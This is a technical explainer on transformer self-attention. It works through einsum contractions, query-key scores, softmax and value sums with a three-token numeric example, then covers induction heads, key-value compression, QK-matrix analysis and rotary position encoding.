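# Self-attention step by step: copying, query-key scores, softmax and weighted value sums

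## Tensors, contractions and the steps of attention

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, use self-attention to move information from one part of their input to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and dropped the recurrent networks that earlier systems had used to process a sentence one position at a time. Self-attention gets its name because it compares a sequence with itself. The translation model also had attention layers in which the translation being written drew on the source sentence.

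A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps a running vector for each token of the input, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds its result back to them. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and running vectors of 768 numbers (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) and everything the layers so far have added.

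A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers. An MLP layer, a small ordinary neural network, acts on each token's vector separately, so only attention layers can move information between tokens. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which perform the same operation independently, each with its own weight matrices (arrays of numbers learned in training). GPT-2 has 12 heads in each attention layer, and each head works in 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in the residual stream.

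The heads in an attention layer are independent, so it is enough to follow one of them. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer differently: they join the outputs of all heads end to end, then multiply the long vector by one large output matrix. If we cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, the product becomes a sum in which each head's output is multiplied only by its own block. Elhage and colleagues use this to treat each head as adding its own contribution to the residual stream. The joined version gives the same numbers and runs faster on hardware.

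### Tensors and contractions

In this field, a tensor is an array of numbers addressed by one or more indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. The token vectors of one input, stacked as rows, form a matrix Z, where Z(t,e) is the number at position e in the vector for token t. Mathematicians define a tensor more abstractly, as a multilinear map, but as Taylor notes, the two definitions agree once a basis is chosen. In a neural network, the computer stores the array.

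To contract two tensors, we multiply them along an index they share and sum over that index. The simplest case is the dot product of two vectors. Yang and Shan (2026), in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation*, use the vectors (3, 2) and (20, 10). If both vectors have the index x, we multiply matching entries and add the products to get 3·20 + 2·10 = 80, a single number with no index. If the second vector has its own index, y, we multiply each entry of the first vector by each entry of the second and don't sum. The result is a matrix with indices x and y, whose rows are (60, 30) and (40, 20). An index that remains in the result is called a free index.

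The result of a contraction keeps only the free indices, the ones not summed over. If one tensor has N indices and another has M, and the contraction sums over K indices they share, the result has N + M − 2K indices, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), states. Multiplying two matrices therefore gives a result with 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 indices, which is another matrix.

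Programmers state contractions with einsum, a function in NumPy, PyTorch and similar libraries that takes the indices as a string. The matrix product is

`C = einsum('ik,kj->ij', A, B)`

The letters before the arrow name the indices of the inputs, and those after it name the indices of the output. Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020) give the full rule in *Talking-Heads Attention*. Einsum stretches every input until it has all the indices, multiplies entry by entry, then sums over each index that is missing from the output. A letter that occurs twice is therefore not always summed. With the same two vectors, `'x,x->'` returns 80, but `'x,x->x'` keeps x and returns the entry-by-entry product (60, 20). `'x,y->y'` sums over x although only one input has it, which gives (100, 50). Einsum can express every contraction, as well as operations that are not contractions, such as the entry-by-entry product.

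Einsum does not work identically in every library. Yang and Shan note that PyTorch accepts a repeated letter within one input, which extracts the diagonal of a matrix, while another library, Semiring Einsum, raises an error on the same string. They wrote a formal definition of einsum and checked its rewriting rules in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Attention needs no einsum string that repeats a letter within one input, so this difference does not affect it.

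A diagram can show the same information. Each tensor is a shape with one line, called a leg, for each index. Joining a leg of one tensor to a leg of another means contracting over that index, and a loose leg is a free index. The notation appendix of *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) joins a matrix with legs i and j to a three-index tensor with legs j, k and l. Joining them at j leaves three loose legs, so the result has the indices i, k and l. For two tensors, the diagram is only slightly easier to read than a formula. Taylor shows a larger gain with a product of ten tensors over thirteen indices. The einsum string is slow to parse, but the diagram has no loose legs, so a reader can see at a glance that the result is a single number.

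Roger Penrose introduced the diagrams in physics in 1971, long before transformers, and they spread through quantum theory, where they are often called tensor networks. *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2021) addresses the same difficulty in ordinary formulas. It names each axis of an array with a word, such as "seq" or "key", so that nobody has to remember whether tokens run along the rows or the columns. In 2024, Taylor applied Penrose's diagrams to GPT-2, redrawing what Elhage and colleagues had earlier shown with informal flowcharts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) extends the notation from analysis to design. It diagrams models built to be interpretable from the start and places the einsum line that computes each diagram next to it.

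### The formula and its steps

The formula as Vaswani and colleagues wrote it is

`Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q K^T / √d) V`

Q, K and V are matrices that hold one query, one key and one value vector per token, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The head compares the query of the token it is updating with the key of every available token. The better the two match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Softmax turns the raw match scores into positive weights that sum to one.

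In the formula, the product Q K^T sums over the entries of the vectors, and softmax runs along the keys, separately for each query. The matrix notation doesn't show this unless the reader already knows what the rows stand for. Chiang and colleagues point out that a reader could instead take the product to sum over the tokens, or softmax to run along the queries, and that code built on the wrong reading may still run without an error.

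Index notation removes the ambiguity. Let t be the query token, which the head is updating, and p a source token, from which the head may take information. Barbiero breaks self-attention into the five steps below, writing t_p where the table has p.

| Step | Formula | Contraction? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the input | Z(t,e) once for the queries; Z(p,e) twice, for keys and values | No |
| 2. Project | q(t,d) = Σ_e Z(t,e) W_Q(e,d), and likewise k(p,d) with W_K and v(p,d) with W_V | Yes, over e |
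| 3. Score each pair | S(t,p) = Σ_d q(t,d) k(p,d) | Yes, over d |
| 4. Normalise | A(t,p) = softmax of S(t,p) along p | No |
| 5. Sum the values | r(t,d) = Σ_p A(t,p) v(p,d) | Yes, over p |

Most presentations skip the copying in step 1, which looks like bookkeeping, but a diagram has to show it because one circle for Z has one set of legs and the calculation needs three. Barbiero draws the copy by branching the legs, and he gives the second and third copies a different token label. The different label makes a table of token pairs possible. If queries and keys shared the index t, the einsum in step 3 could only match each token with itself.

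S(t,p) is the pair's attention score, which Barbiero calls the "affinity". A(t,p) is the attention weight, and the matrix A is the head's attention pattern on that input.

A working head has three more parts, which Barbiero leaves out of his introductory account and puts back when he writes out the code of Steerling-8B, a language model whose developers designed it to be interpretable. One is the division by √d. It is a constant, and Shazeer and colleagues drop it from their pseudocode on the ground that the projection matrices can absorb it. Another is the mask. A language model that predicts the next token must not draw on tokens that come later, so before softmax it adds a matrix M to the scores, with 0 where p is t or earlier and minus infinity where p comes after t. The last is the output matrix W_O, which carries the result r from the head's few dimensions back to the width of the residual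 stream, and this is one more contraction, over d. With everything in place, one head computes

`h = softmax( (Z W_Q)(Z W_K)^T / √d + M ) Z W_V W_O`

and adds h to the residual stream. Z occurs three times on the right-hand side, once for each copy.

### Where the diagrams stop being exact

Barbiero writes that his tensor diagrams are exact for multilinear operations, but that nonlinearities, masking and discrete operations such as top-k (keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero) need ad hoc extensions. An operation is multilinear if it is linear in each of its inputs while the others stay fixed. Scoring is multilinear, since doubling every query doubles every score. Softmax is not, because its weights must sum to one and so cannot all double when the scores do. Copying is not multilinear either, since two copies of one array can be multiplied together, as in step 3.

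We can do the contractions in a network in any order without changing the result, so we can multiply two weight matrices together before an input arrives, or regroup the terms in whatever way is easiest to interpret. We can't regroup contractions across a softmax, because it is nonlinear. Taylor draws a "bubble" around everything that must go through a nonlinear function. We have to contract everything inside the bubble to a single tensor and apply the function before continuing. In an attention head, the bubble encloses steps 2 and 3 on the query and key side. The values stay outside it, which is why we can study the two halves of a head separately.

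*Graphical einops* (Wang-Maścianica and Khatri, 2026) attributes the difficulty of diagramming attention to two drawing traditions that disagree about what it means to put two things side by side. In Penrose's tradition, a line is an index that can be bent freely, and the picture has no direction. In flowcharts, a line carries data from earlier to later, and it can fork because data can be copied. Attention needs both the joined lines of Penrose's diagrams and the forks of flowcharts. The paper draws each axis as a tube with data wires running inside it, so that the edge of the tube gives the index reading and the wires give the flowchart reading. For operations that only rearrange, repeat or drop entries, a mechanical procedure can decide whether two diagrams compute the same thing. This guarantee does not cover softmax or any step that sums over an index. The notation therefore handles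 copying better, but it still represents softmax only as a label.

Barbiero's claim that his diagrams map one to one onto einsum code therefore holds only for the contractions in attention. In his Steerling-8B listing, the softmax is an ordinary function call between two einsum lines, and the mask is an addition. He also concedes that the diagrams grow with the model until a full architecture no longer fits comfortably in a paper, and he recommends small tensor diagrams for the parts alongside a coarser kind of diagram for the whole.

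### An example with three tokens

One small head is enough to show every step in numbers. Its input has three tokens, and the residual stream has three dimensions, each of which stands for one feature, meaning a recognisable property of the input:

- z1 = (1, 0, 0), a token with feature 1 only
- z2 = (0, 1, 0), a token with feature 2 only
- z3 = (0, 1, 1), a token with features 2 and 3

In real models, features need not line up with single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate therefore has no special meaning there, and a feature is a direction in the space. Lining the features up with the coordinates keeps the arithmetic short.

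The head works in two dimensions, so W_Q, W_K and W_V each have three rows and two columns:

| Row | W_Q | W_K | W_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Feature 3 | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (0, −3) |

Vectors are rows here, so a token's query is q = z W_Q. Each row of the table is one feature's contribution to the query, key or value of a token that has it. For example, a feature 1 token gets a query of zero. Many papers, including the one by Elhage and colleagues, use column vectors and write the same products in reverse order.

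The output matrix W_O has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It sends the head's first dimension to feature 1 and its second to feature 3, so this head cannot write to feature 2.

The mask is the usual one for a language model. Token 1 can take information only from itself, token 2 from tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 from all three.

Z is square, with three tokens and three features, so the example also allows the mistake that Chiang and colleagues warn about. Code that contracted W_Q with the token index of Z instead of the feature index would run without an error and return an array of the right shape containing the wrong queries.

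## Copying the input and making queries, keys and values

The code that Barbiero gives for Steerling-8B makes the queries, keys and values from Z in three lines:

```
q = einsum('te,ed->td', Z, W_Q)
k = einsum('pe,ed->pd', Z, W_K)
v = einsum('pe,ed->pd', Z, W_V)
```

The computer stores Z once and passes it to each line. Switching from t to p doesn't change the keys, because an einsum letter has meaning only within its own call, so `'te,ed->td'` in the second line would return the same keys. The different letters matter in the later steps that use the results. If the keys also used t, the scoring line `'td,pd->tp'` would become `'td,td->t'`, and in the three-token example it would return only each token's score with itself (0, 1, 0).

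The values need the letter p for a different reason. The last step, `'tp,pd->td'`, multiplies each source token's value by its weight and adds up the results. With t on the values, the step would be `'tp,td->td'`. Like the previous mistake, this would run without an error, but einsum would sum the weights over p to one and return each token's own value, whatever the attention pattern.

For the example head, the three lines give these vectors:

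| Token | Features | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The projections are linear and token 3 has two features, so its query, key and value are each the sum of two rows of the corresponding weight matrix. Its query is (1, 0) + (1, 2) = (2, 2), its key is (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), and its value is (0, 4) + (0, −3) = (0, 1). Because its key is zero, its score with any query is zero, but softmax still gives it a positive weight.

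Self-attention uses separate matrices for queries, keys and values because the three can depend on quite different properties of a token. A token's query determines which sources it draws on, its key determines which tokens draw on it, and its value determines what they get. If W_Q and W_K were the same matrix, the score of t with p would always equal the score of p with t. In the example, token 3 scores 4 with token 1, while token 1 scores 0 with token 3 (though the mask removes the second score). A separate value matrix lets a head find a token by one property and move different information from it.

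The projections also discard most of the input. In GPT-2 each one maps 768 numbers to 64, so there are at least 704 independent directions in which the residual stream can change without changing that head's query. The key and value projections discard other sets of directions. Queries and keys must have the same width because the head multiplies them entry by entry. Boué (2025) points out in *Deep learning for pedestrians* that values can have a different width, although designers usually make all three the same width.

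### Why copying makes a head nonlinear

Copying is linear, so if Z doubles, all three copies double. An attention head becomes nonlinear when it multiplies copies together, which, as Taylor notes, amounts to raising the input to a power. It does this twice, first multiplying the query copy by the key copy to get scores, and then multiplying the weights, which depend on both of those copies, by the value copy.

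Doubling Z in the example doubles every query, key and value. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it grows by a factor of four. Token 3's scores with tokens 1, 2 and 3 go from 4, 2 and 0 to 16, 8 and 0. After division by √2 and softmax, its weights go from 0.768, 0.187 and 0.045 to 0.997, 0.003 and 0.000, so token 2 nearly drops out of the weighted sum. In a linear head, the weights would not change and the output would double.

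Softmax is only part of the reason a head is nonlinear in Z. Without softmax, doubling Z would make the scores four times as large and the values twice as large, so the output would grow eightfold. If the attention weights are held fixed at recorded values, the head no longer multiplies copies of Z together and becomes linear in Z.

A trained transformer would not show this effect, because of layer normalisation. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied apply it every time a layer reads from the residual stream. For each token's vector, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Without the learned weights and constants, token 3's vector (0, 1, 1) and the doubled vector (0, 2, 2) both become (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71), so the head's input and everything that follows are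 the same.

Layer normalisation removes only the overall size of the vector, though. If we double feature 3 alone, the vector becomes (0, 1, 2), which normalises to (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Its direction has changed, and so have all three copies. The entry for feature 2 also moves from 0.71 to 0, although we changed only feature 3. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by folding every part of layer normalisation except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices, and treating the division as a rescaling that varies from one vector to the next. They concede that this makes it hard to compare contributions that have passed through different layers.

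### Testing the three routes one at a time

A change to a token's vector can therefore alter a head's output through the query, the key or the value. Backpropagation computes how a network's error responds to small changes in each of its numbers. In Boué's derivation, the signal passed back to a head's input is the sum of three terms, one each for the query, key and value.

That sum is exact for very small changes, but the routes interact when the changes are larger. Doubling only the query copy or only the key copy in the example gives token 3 the weights 0.941, 0.056 and 0.003. Doubling both gives the weights found above, 0.997, 0.003 and 0.000. Doubling only the value copy does not change the weights.

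Since a program can pass a different array to each of the three einsum lines, it's easy to test the routes separately. Suppose someone wants to know why token 3 puts most of its weight on token 1, and tries swapping in token 2's vector, which lacks feature 3:

| What token 3 takes from token 2 | Token 3's weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.768, 0.187, 0.045 |
| Query only | 0.401, 0.401, 0.198 |
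| Key only | 0.673, 0.164, 0.164 |
| Value only | 0.768, 0.187, 0.045 |
| All three | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

When token 3 uses token 2's query, it gives tokens 1 and 2 equal weight. Only the query has changed, so token 3's preference for token 1 over token 2 must come from what feature 3 adds to the query. Swapping the query, key and value together also removes the preference, but it raises token 3's weight on itself to a third, partly because of the new key. The last row alone therefore can't separate the effect of the query from that of the key. Swapping only the value leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes what token 3 takes from itself from (0, 1) to (0, 4).

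The routes also differ in how far a change spreads. Changing one token's query alters only that token's row of the attention pattern. Changing its key can alter all the weights in the row of every later token that can attend to it, because softmax makes the weights in a row depend on each other.

### Composition and the induction head

From the second layer on, a head's input includes whatever earlier heads have added to the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries, keys or values. This is called Q-, K- or V-composition, respectively. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* gives this as the usual definition, then reports that its first attempt to make composition measurable was too coarse for real systems.

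Taylor counts the paths through two attention layers without MLPs. The second layer reads three copies of its input, which is the sum of the original input and the first layer's output. Choosing one part of the sum for each copy gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. The original input and the first layer's output can also skip the second layer, which makes ten. Three of the ten paths involve no composition, three involve one, and four involve two or three. Taylor adds that this expansion is only approximate for Q- and K-composition, because softmax does not act on each part of a sum separately.

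V-composition is simpler than Q- and K-composition. If head 1 moves information from token p to token s and head 2 moves it on from s to t, the pair behaves like one head that moves it from p to t. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head, and its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would together act like one head that attends two tokens back. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single head this way because they change where the later head attends.

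The best-known case of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take Taylor's example, a text that contains "The quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown", where the model should predict "fox". Two heads in different layers are enough:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The vector at "fox" now also carries the information that "brown" came before it. Researchers call this a previous-token head.
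2. In a later layer, the induction head makes its query at the final "brown" from that token's own identity.
3. It makes its keys from the records that the previous-token head left. The key at "fox" is therefore "brown", which matches the query, and "fox" gets a high weight.
4. It makes its values from each token's own identity, so it moves "fox" to the final position, and the model's probability for "fox" goes up.

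This mechanism depends on three separate copies of the input. Queries and values use a token's identity, and keys use what came before it. If the keys also used the token's identity, the final "brown" would match the earlier "brown" and the head would copy the wrong word.

Taylor built this circuit by hand and ran it on six random vectors repeated three times. The large attention weights were on the tokens that had followed the current token in earlier repetitions. Elhage and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained two-layer model without MLP layers, on random tokens repeated three times. Random tokens are a demanding test because the model can't rely on common word sequences. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as the mechanism requires, and they report that induction heads in large models use the same K-composition with a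 previous-token head. Models that write position information into the residual stream can also form induction heads in a second way.

They also tried to measure composition from the weights alone. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the matrix the earlier head writes through by the matrix the later head reads through, then divided the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. In their original diagram, the only notable composition was K-composition with a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in the code that computed the sizes. The corrected diagram shows the same K-composition, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So the two-head account above is the minimal version, and the mechanism is somewhat more complicated even in a tiny trained model.

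Induction heads also show why swapping inputs can be better than relying on gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes. When an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the key hardly changes the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues warn that a gradient-based method would then assign little importance to the token before the attended one, even though that token produces the match.

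### Measuring the query, key and value routes in trained models

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, measured how much each route matters in three small open models. In their task, the model has to detect a change to its own internal state. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers either leave the model alone or add a vector to the residual stream at one of the words, without changing the text. The model must name the altered position or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so they need no second model to judge it.

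The added vector stands for a concept. It is the model's internal state on "Tell me about" followed by a word, minus the average state over many words. The accuracies below are for the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration, with the layer and strength tuned for each model. On test prompts, the models named the right position in 54% (Qwen3-4B), 44% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 66% (Gemma-3-12B) of cases. Guessing among the ten positions would get 10%. Random vectors of the same size gave 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, so a large disturbance alone is not enough for the models to name the position.

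They then found 32 heads in the middle layers of each model, 3 to 4% of all its heads, that affect whether the model reports a change at all, and called them gate heads. Restoring these heads' outputs to their undisturbed values raised "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. One or two heads in a later layer mainly select which position the model names.

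To separate the routes inside the gate heads, Zou and colleagues split the change in each attention score into two terms. Write k and q for the undisturbed key and query, Δk and Δq for the changes, and q′ = q + Δq for the query after the injection. Then

`change in score = ( Δk·q′ + k·Δq ) / √d`

They subtracted one term at a time from the scores at the final token of the prompt, let the rest of the model run, and counted correct answers. They likewise split the change in the heads' output into a part due to changed values and a part due to changed weights. Each figure below comes from 30,000 trials with 100 of the successful concepts.

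| Model | Correct, nothing removed | Query term removed | Key term removed | Value term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% | 13.9% |

Removing the key term caused a drop of 4.0 to 25.4 percentage points, while removing the query term caused a drop of 0.6 to 4.7. Over the whole prompt, the query term's vector was 0.63 to 1.63 times the size of the key term's, but it was spread thinly over many tokens and changed the weights much less.

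The comparison needs care for two reasons. First, the design favours the key side, because the researchers disturb the source tokens directly, while the query at the end of the prompt changes only through what earlier layers have carried there. Second, the split assigns the product Δk·Δq to the key term. In the doubled toy input, the query and key change by the same factor and token 3's score with token 1 rises by 12 before the division by √2, yet the formula assigns 8 to the key and 4 to the query. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this choice and say that the shared product is not negligible in Gemma, where the query changed by about a quarter of its length. The product could account for much of the narrow gap in Llama. It is less likely to explain Gemma's gap of 25.4 against 0.6, unless the change in the keys lines up far better with the change in the query than with the original query.

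The value column has the largest effects in all three models, though the same caveat applies because the split assigns the joint effect of changed values and changed weights to the value term. In these heads, changes in the information copied mattered more than changes in where the heads attended. Comparing only the attention patterns with and without the injection would have missed most of the effect.

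To study why the models detect some concepts better than others, Zou and colleagues also compared the successful concepts with a sample from the least successful ones. The dominant part of the change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the successful concepts, while its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. This is a correlation, and they leave direct intervention on the alignment between keys and queries to future work.

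### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Queries, keys and values also differ in how long a model must store them. When a model generates text, it uses a token's query once, to update that token. Every later token needs the earlier token's key and value again, so the model keeps them in a cache. A GPT-2 layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions stores 12 × 64 × 2 = 1,536 numbers for every token. Over long texts and many layers, the cache takes up a lot of memory, so designers reduce the memory used by keys and values and leave the queries unchanged.

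In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own W_Q, but the heads in a group share one W_K and one W_V. Four groups of three heads would cut GPT-2's 1,536 key and value numbers to 512. In the extreme case, multi-query attention, all heads of a layer form a single group. Heads in a group can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ, but they compare those queries with the same keys and use the same values. All three models in the introspection study use grouped-query attention. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 query heads per layer and 8 sets of keys and values.

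Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses instead. The layer first projects each token to one short vector c, and every head computes its key and value from that:

```
c = einsum('pe,el->pl', Z, W_C)
k = einsum('pl,ld->pd', c, U_K)
v = einsum('pl,ld->pd', c, U_V)
```

All heads in a layer share W_C, but each head has its own U_K and U_V. The cache needs to hold only c (actual designs add a small extra key for position). In effect, each head's W_K is the product W_C U_K and its W_V is W_C U_V. Any information W_C discards is missing from the keys and values of every head in the layer. In the tests above, changing c affects both the keys and the values, so an experimenter has to intervene after the second and third lines to separate their effects. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) covers both designs and several newer variants, including one that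 combines grouping with a latent vector.

Both designs are in use in the strongest open models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compared eleven of these models as of 22 September 2026. Some use grouped-query attention throughout. Others combine latent compression with sparse attention, in which a token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, and a few mix attention with recurrent layers. All eleven still look up individual earlier tokens in some layers. OpenPangu-2.0-Flash, a 92-billion-parameter model, combines latent compression with sparse attention. *QRAE* (2026) searched it for heads that respond to relevant evidence in a long context, and found them among the main latent-attention heads, not the auxiliary indexing heads.

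## Query-key affinity: one score for each pair of tokens

Once a head has its queries and keys, one line of code scores every pair of tokens:

`S = einsum('td,pd->tp', q, k)`

Each entry of S is the dot product of one token's query with one token's key. The example head gives these scores:

| Query token | Score with token 1 | Score with token 2 | Score with token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
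| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Token 3's query is (2, 2) and token 1's key is (1, 1), so their score is 2·1 + 2·1 = 4. The mask will remove the three entries above the diagonal, which all happen to be 0 here.

### The score as a bilinear form

A query is z_t W_Q and a key is z_p W_K, so we can write the score directly in terms of the two residual-stream vectors:

`S(t,p) = (z_t W_Q)(z_p W_K)^T = z_t W_Q W_K^T z_p^T = z_t W_QK z_p^T`

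The product W_QK = W_Q W_K^T is the head's QK matrix. It has a row and a column for each dimension of the residual stream. The formula is bilinear, the name for a multilinear operation with two inputs. In the example:

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature 1 | Key-side feature 2 | Key-side feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Token 3 has features 2 and 3, so multiplying z3 by this matrix adds the last two rows and gives (4, 2, −2). The dot products of that vector with z1, z2 and z3 are 4, 2 and 2 − 2 = 0, the same scores as before. Each entry of the matrix is the amount that one pair of features adds to a score, so researchers can split a score into contributions from feature pairs.

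No one runs a model using the collapsed form, which Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient" as an implementation. A GPT-2 head needs 64 multiplications to score a pair of tokens from their query and key, but would need 768 working through W_QK. The collapsed form is useful for analysis because it contains all the information in the weights about which pairs score highly.

Some models also add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key. The score then has three extra terms: one that depends only on t, one that depends only on p, and a constant. The term in p gives some source tokens an advantage whatever the query is. Elhage and colleagues fold biases into the weights by adding a residual-stream coordinate that always equals 1, so the bilinear form also covers this case.

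### Asymmetry and rank

W_QK does not have to be symmetric. In the example, feature 3 on the query side and feature 1 on the key side add 3 to a score, but feature 1 on the query side and feature 3 on the key side add nothing. A head can therefore attend from a verb to its subject without attending from the subject to the verb.

The rank of W_QK (the number of independent directions that affect its scores) is at most the width of the head. The example matrix is 3 × 3 but the head is only two dimensions wide, so at least one direction on each side has no effect on any score. On the query side, that direction is feature 1. On the key side, it is an equal mix of features 2 and 3. This is token 3's vector, so token 3's key is zero. A GPT-2 head has a QK matrix with 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64.

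The low rank limits how many properties a head can match on. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads on a retrieval task in which the correct source token shared two hidden properties with the query. They varied how many dimensions each property needed. The head kept the properties apart when both fitted into its width. Otherwise, it represented them in shared dimensions, and parts of one property in the query then interacted with parts of the other in the key to affect the score.

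In Llama 3.1-8B, individual properties take up a small part of a head's 128-dimensional query-key space. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a category named in the prompt, and each category first tested, such as fruits or animals, took up a single dimension. Matching the order in which items had appeared took two or three dimensions, and matching the identity of a word took nine or ten. However, swapping the category dimensions between keys moved only part of the attention, so these heads must also match on something else. People also have to decide in advance which property to look for, so the method can't list everything a head matches on.

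### Why the score is divided by √d

Vaswani and colleagues justify the division by √d with a variance argument. Suppose that the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then:

1. Each product q_i k_i has mean 0 and variance 1 · 1 = 1.
2. The score is a sum of d independent products, so it has mean 0 and variance d.
3. The typical size of a score is the standard deviation, √d. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

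At GPT-2's head width of 64, raw scores would typically be around 8 in size. After softmax, a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other, while a gap of 1 makes it only 2.7 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make softmax's gradients extremely small, so that the head would barely learn. They cited indirect evidence from earlier work, which compared dot-product attention without the division to additive attention, which scores a pair with a small neural network. The two performed similarly at small widths, but dot-product attention did worse at large ones.

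In the example d is 2, so the division is mild. Token 3's scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.83, 1.41 and 0.

The argument for dividing the scores by √d_k applies to a network with random weights. Training makes queries and keys depend on each other, since a useful head must give some pairs consistently high scores, and the formula doesn't limit how large W_Q and W_K can grow. Since these matrices could absorb the constant, the effect of the division is to change where training starts.

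### Query and key coordinates have no fixed meaning

The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QK = W_Q W_K^T, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible d × d matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M^−1)^T leaves W_QK unchanged, because M and M^−1 cancel. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states that this is an exact symmetry of attention, which leaves every score, weight and later output unchanged.

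A simple case is to multiply the two query coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the two key coordinates by 0.1 and 10. Token 3's query goes from (2, 2) to (20, 0.2), and token 1's key from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10). Their score is 20·0.1 + 0.2·10 = 4, as before. Each coordinate still contributes 2, although the new query's first coordinate is a hundred times its second, so the size of a query coordinate alone doesn't show how much it matters to the score.

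The angle between a query and a key also depends on the choice of coordinates. Before the rescaling, the two vectors pointed in the same direction, so their cosine (the dot product divided by the product of their lengths) was 1. After the rescaling, it is 0.02. The cosine's sign can't change, because the dot product stays the same and lengths are positive.

In GPT-2, W_Q and W_K together contain 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 numbers, but a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64 has only 94,208 degrees of freedom. The difference is 4,096 = 64 × 64, the number of entries in M.

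This freedom is a problem for tools that measure a head through its weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied ranking heads by the size of their gradients, which engineers do to decide which heads to delete. Multiplying a head's W_Q by c and its W_K by 1/c leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the gradient of W_Q by c and multiplies that of W_K by c. Kim proves that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking, provided the gradients are not zero.

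Kim then compared the rankings before and after rescaling in 66 tests on language classifiers. In the median test, only one of the top three heads stayed the same. In the most striking case, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but gradient ranking chose different heads to delete from each. The two sets of 22 deleted heads differed by four, and deleting them left one version with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%, which is close to guessing. Kim chose the rescalings in these tests. The query and key matrices of eight public models were only slightly out of balance as released, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 balanced them. But some compression methods shift scale from one matrix to another before anyone computes a gradient, so larger imbalances can arise unintentionally.

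### Rotary encoding adds distance to the score

So far, the score depends only on the two residual-stream vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector for each position to the token embeddings, so that position was part of z. Rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, instead changes the queries and keys:

1. Split the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane.
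2. In plane j, rotate the query of the token at position t by the angle ω_j·t and the key of the token at position p by ω_j·p. The speed ω_j differs from plane to plane, from fast to very slow.
3. Take the dot product as usual.

Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the angles matters. *LoopGuard* (2026) writes out the algebra, and the result is

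`S(t,p) = Σ_j |q_j| |k_j| cos( φ_j + ω_j (t − p) )`

Here q_j and k_j are the parts of the query and key in plane j, and φ_j is the angle from k_j to q_j before any rotation. The score depends on position only through the distance t − p.

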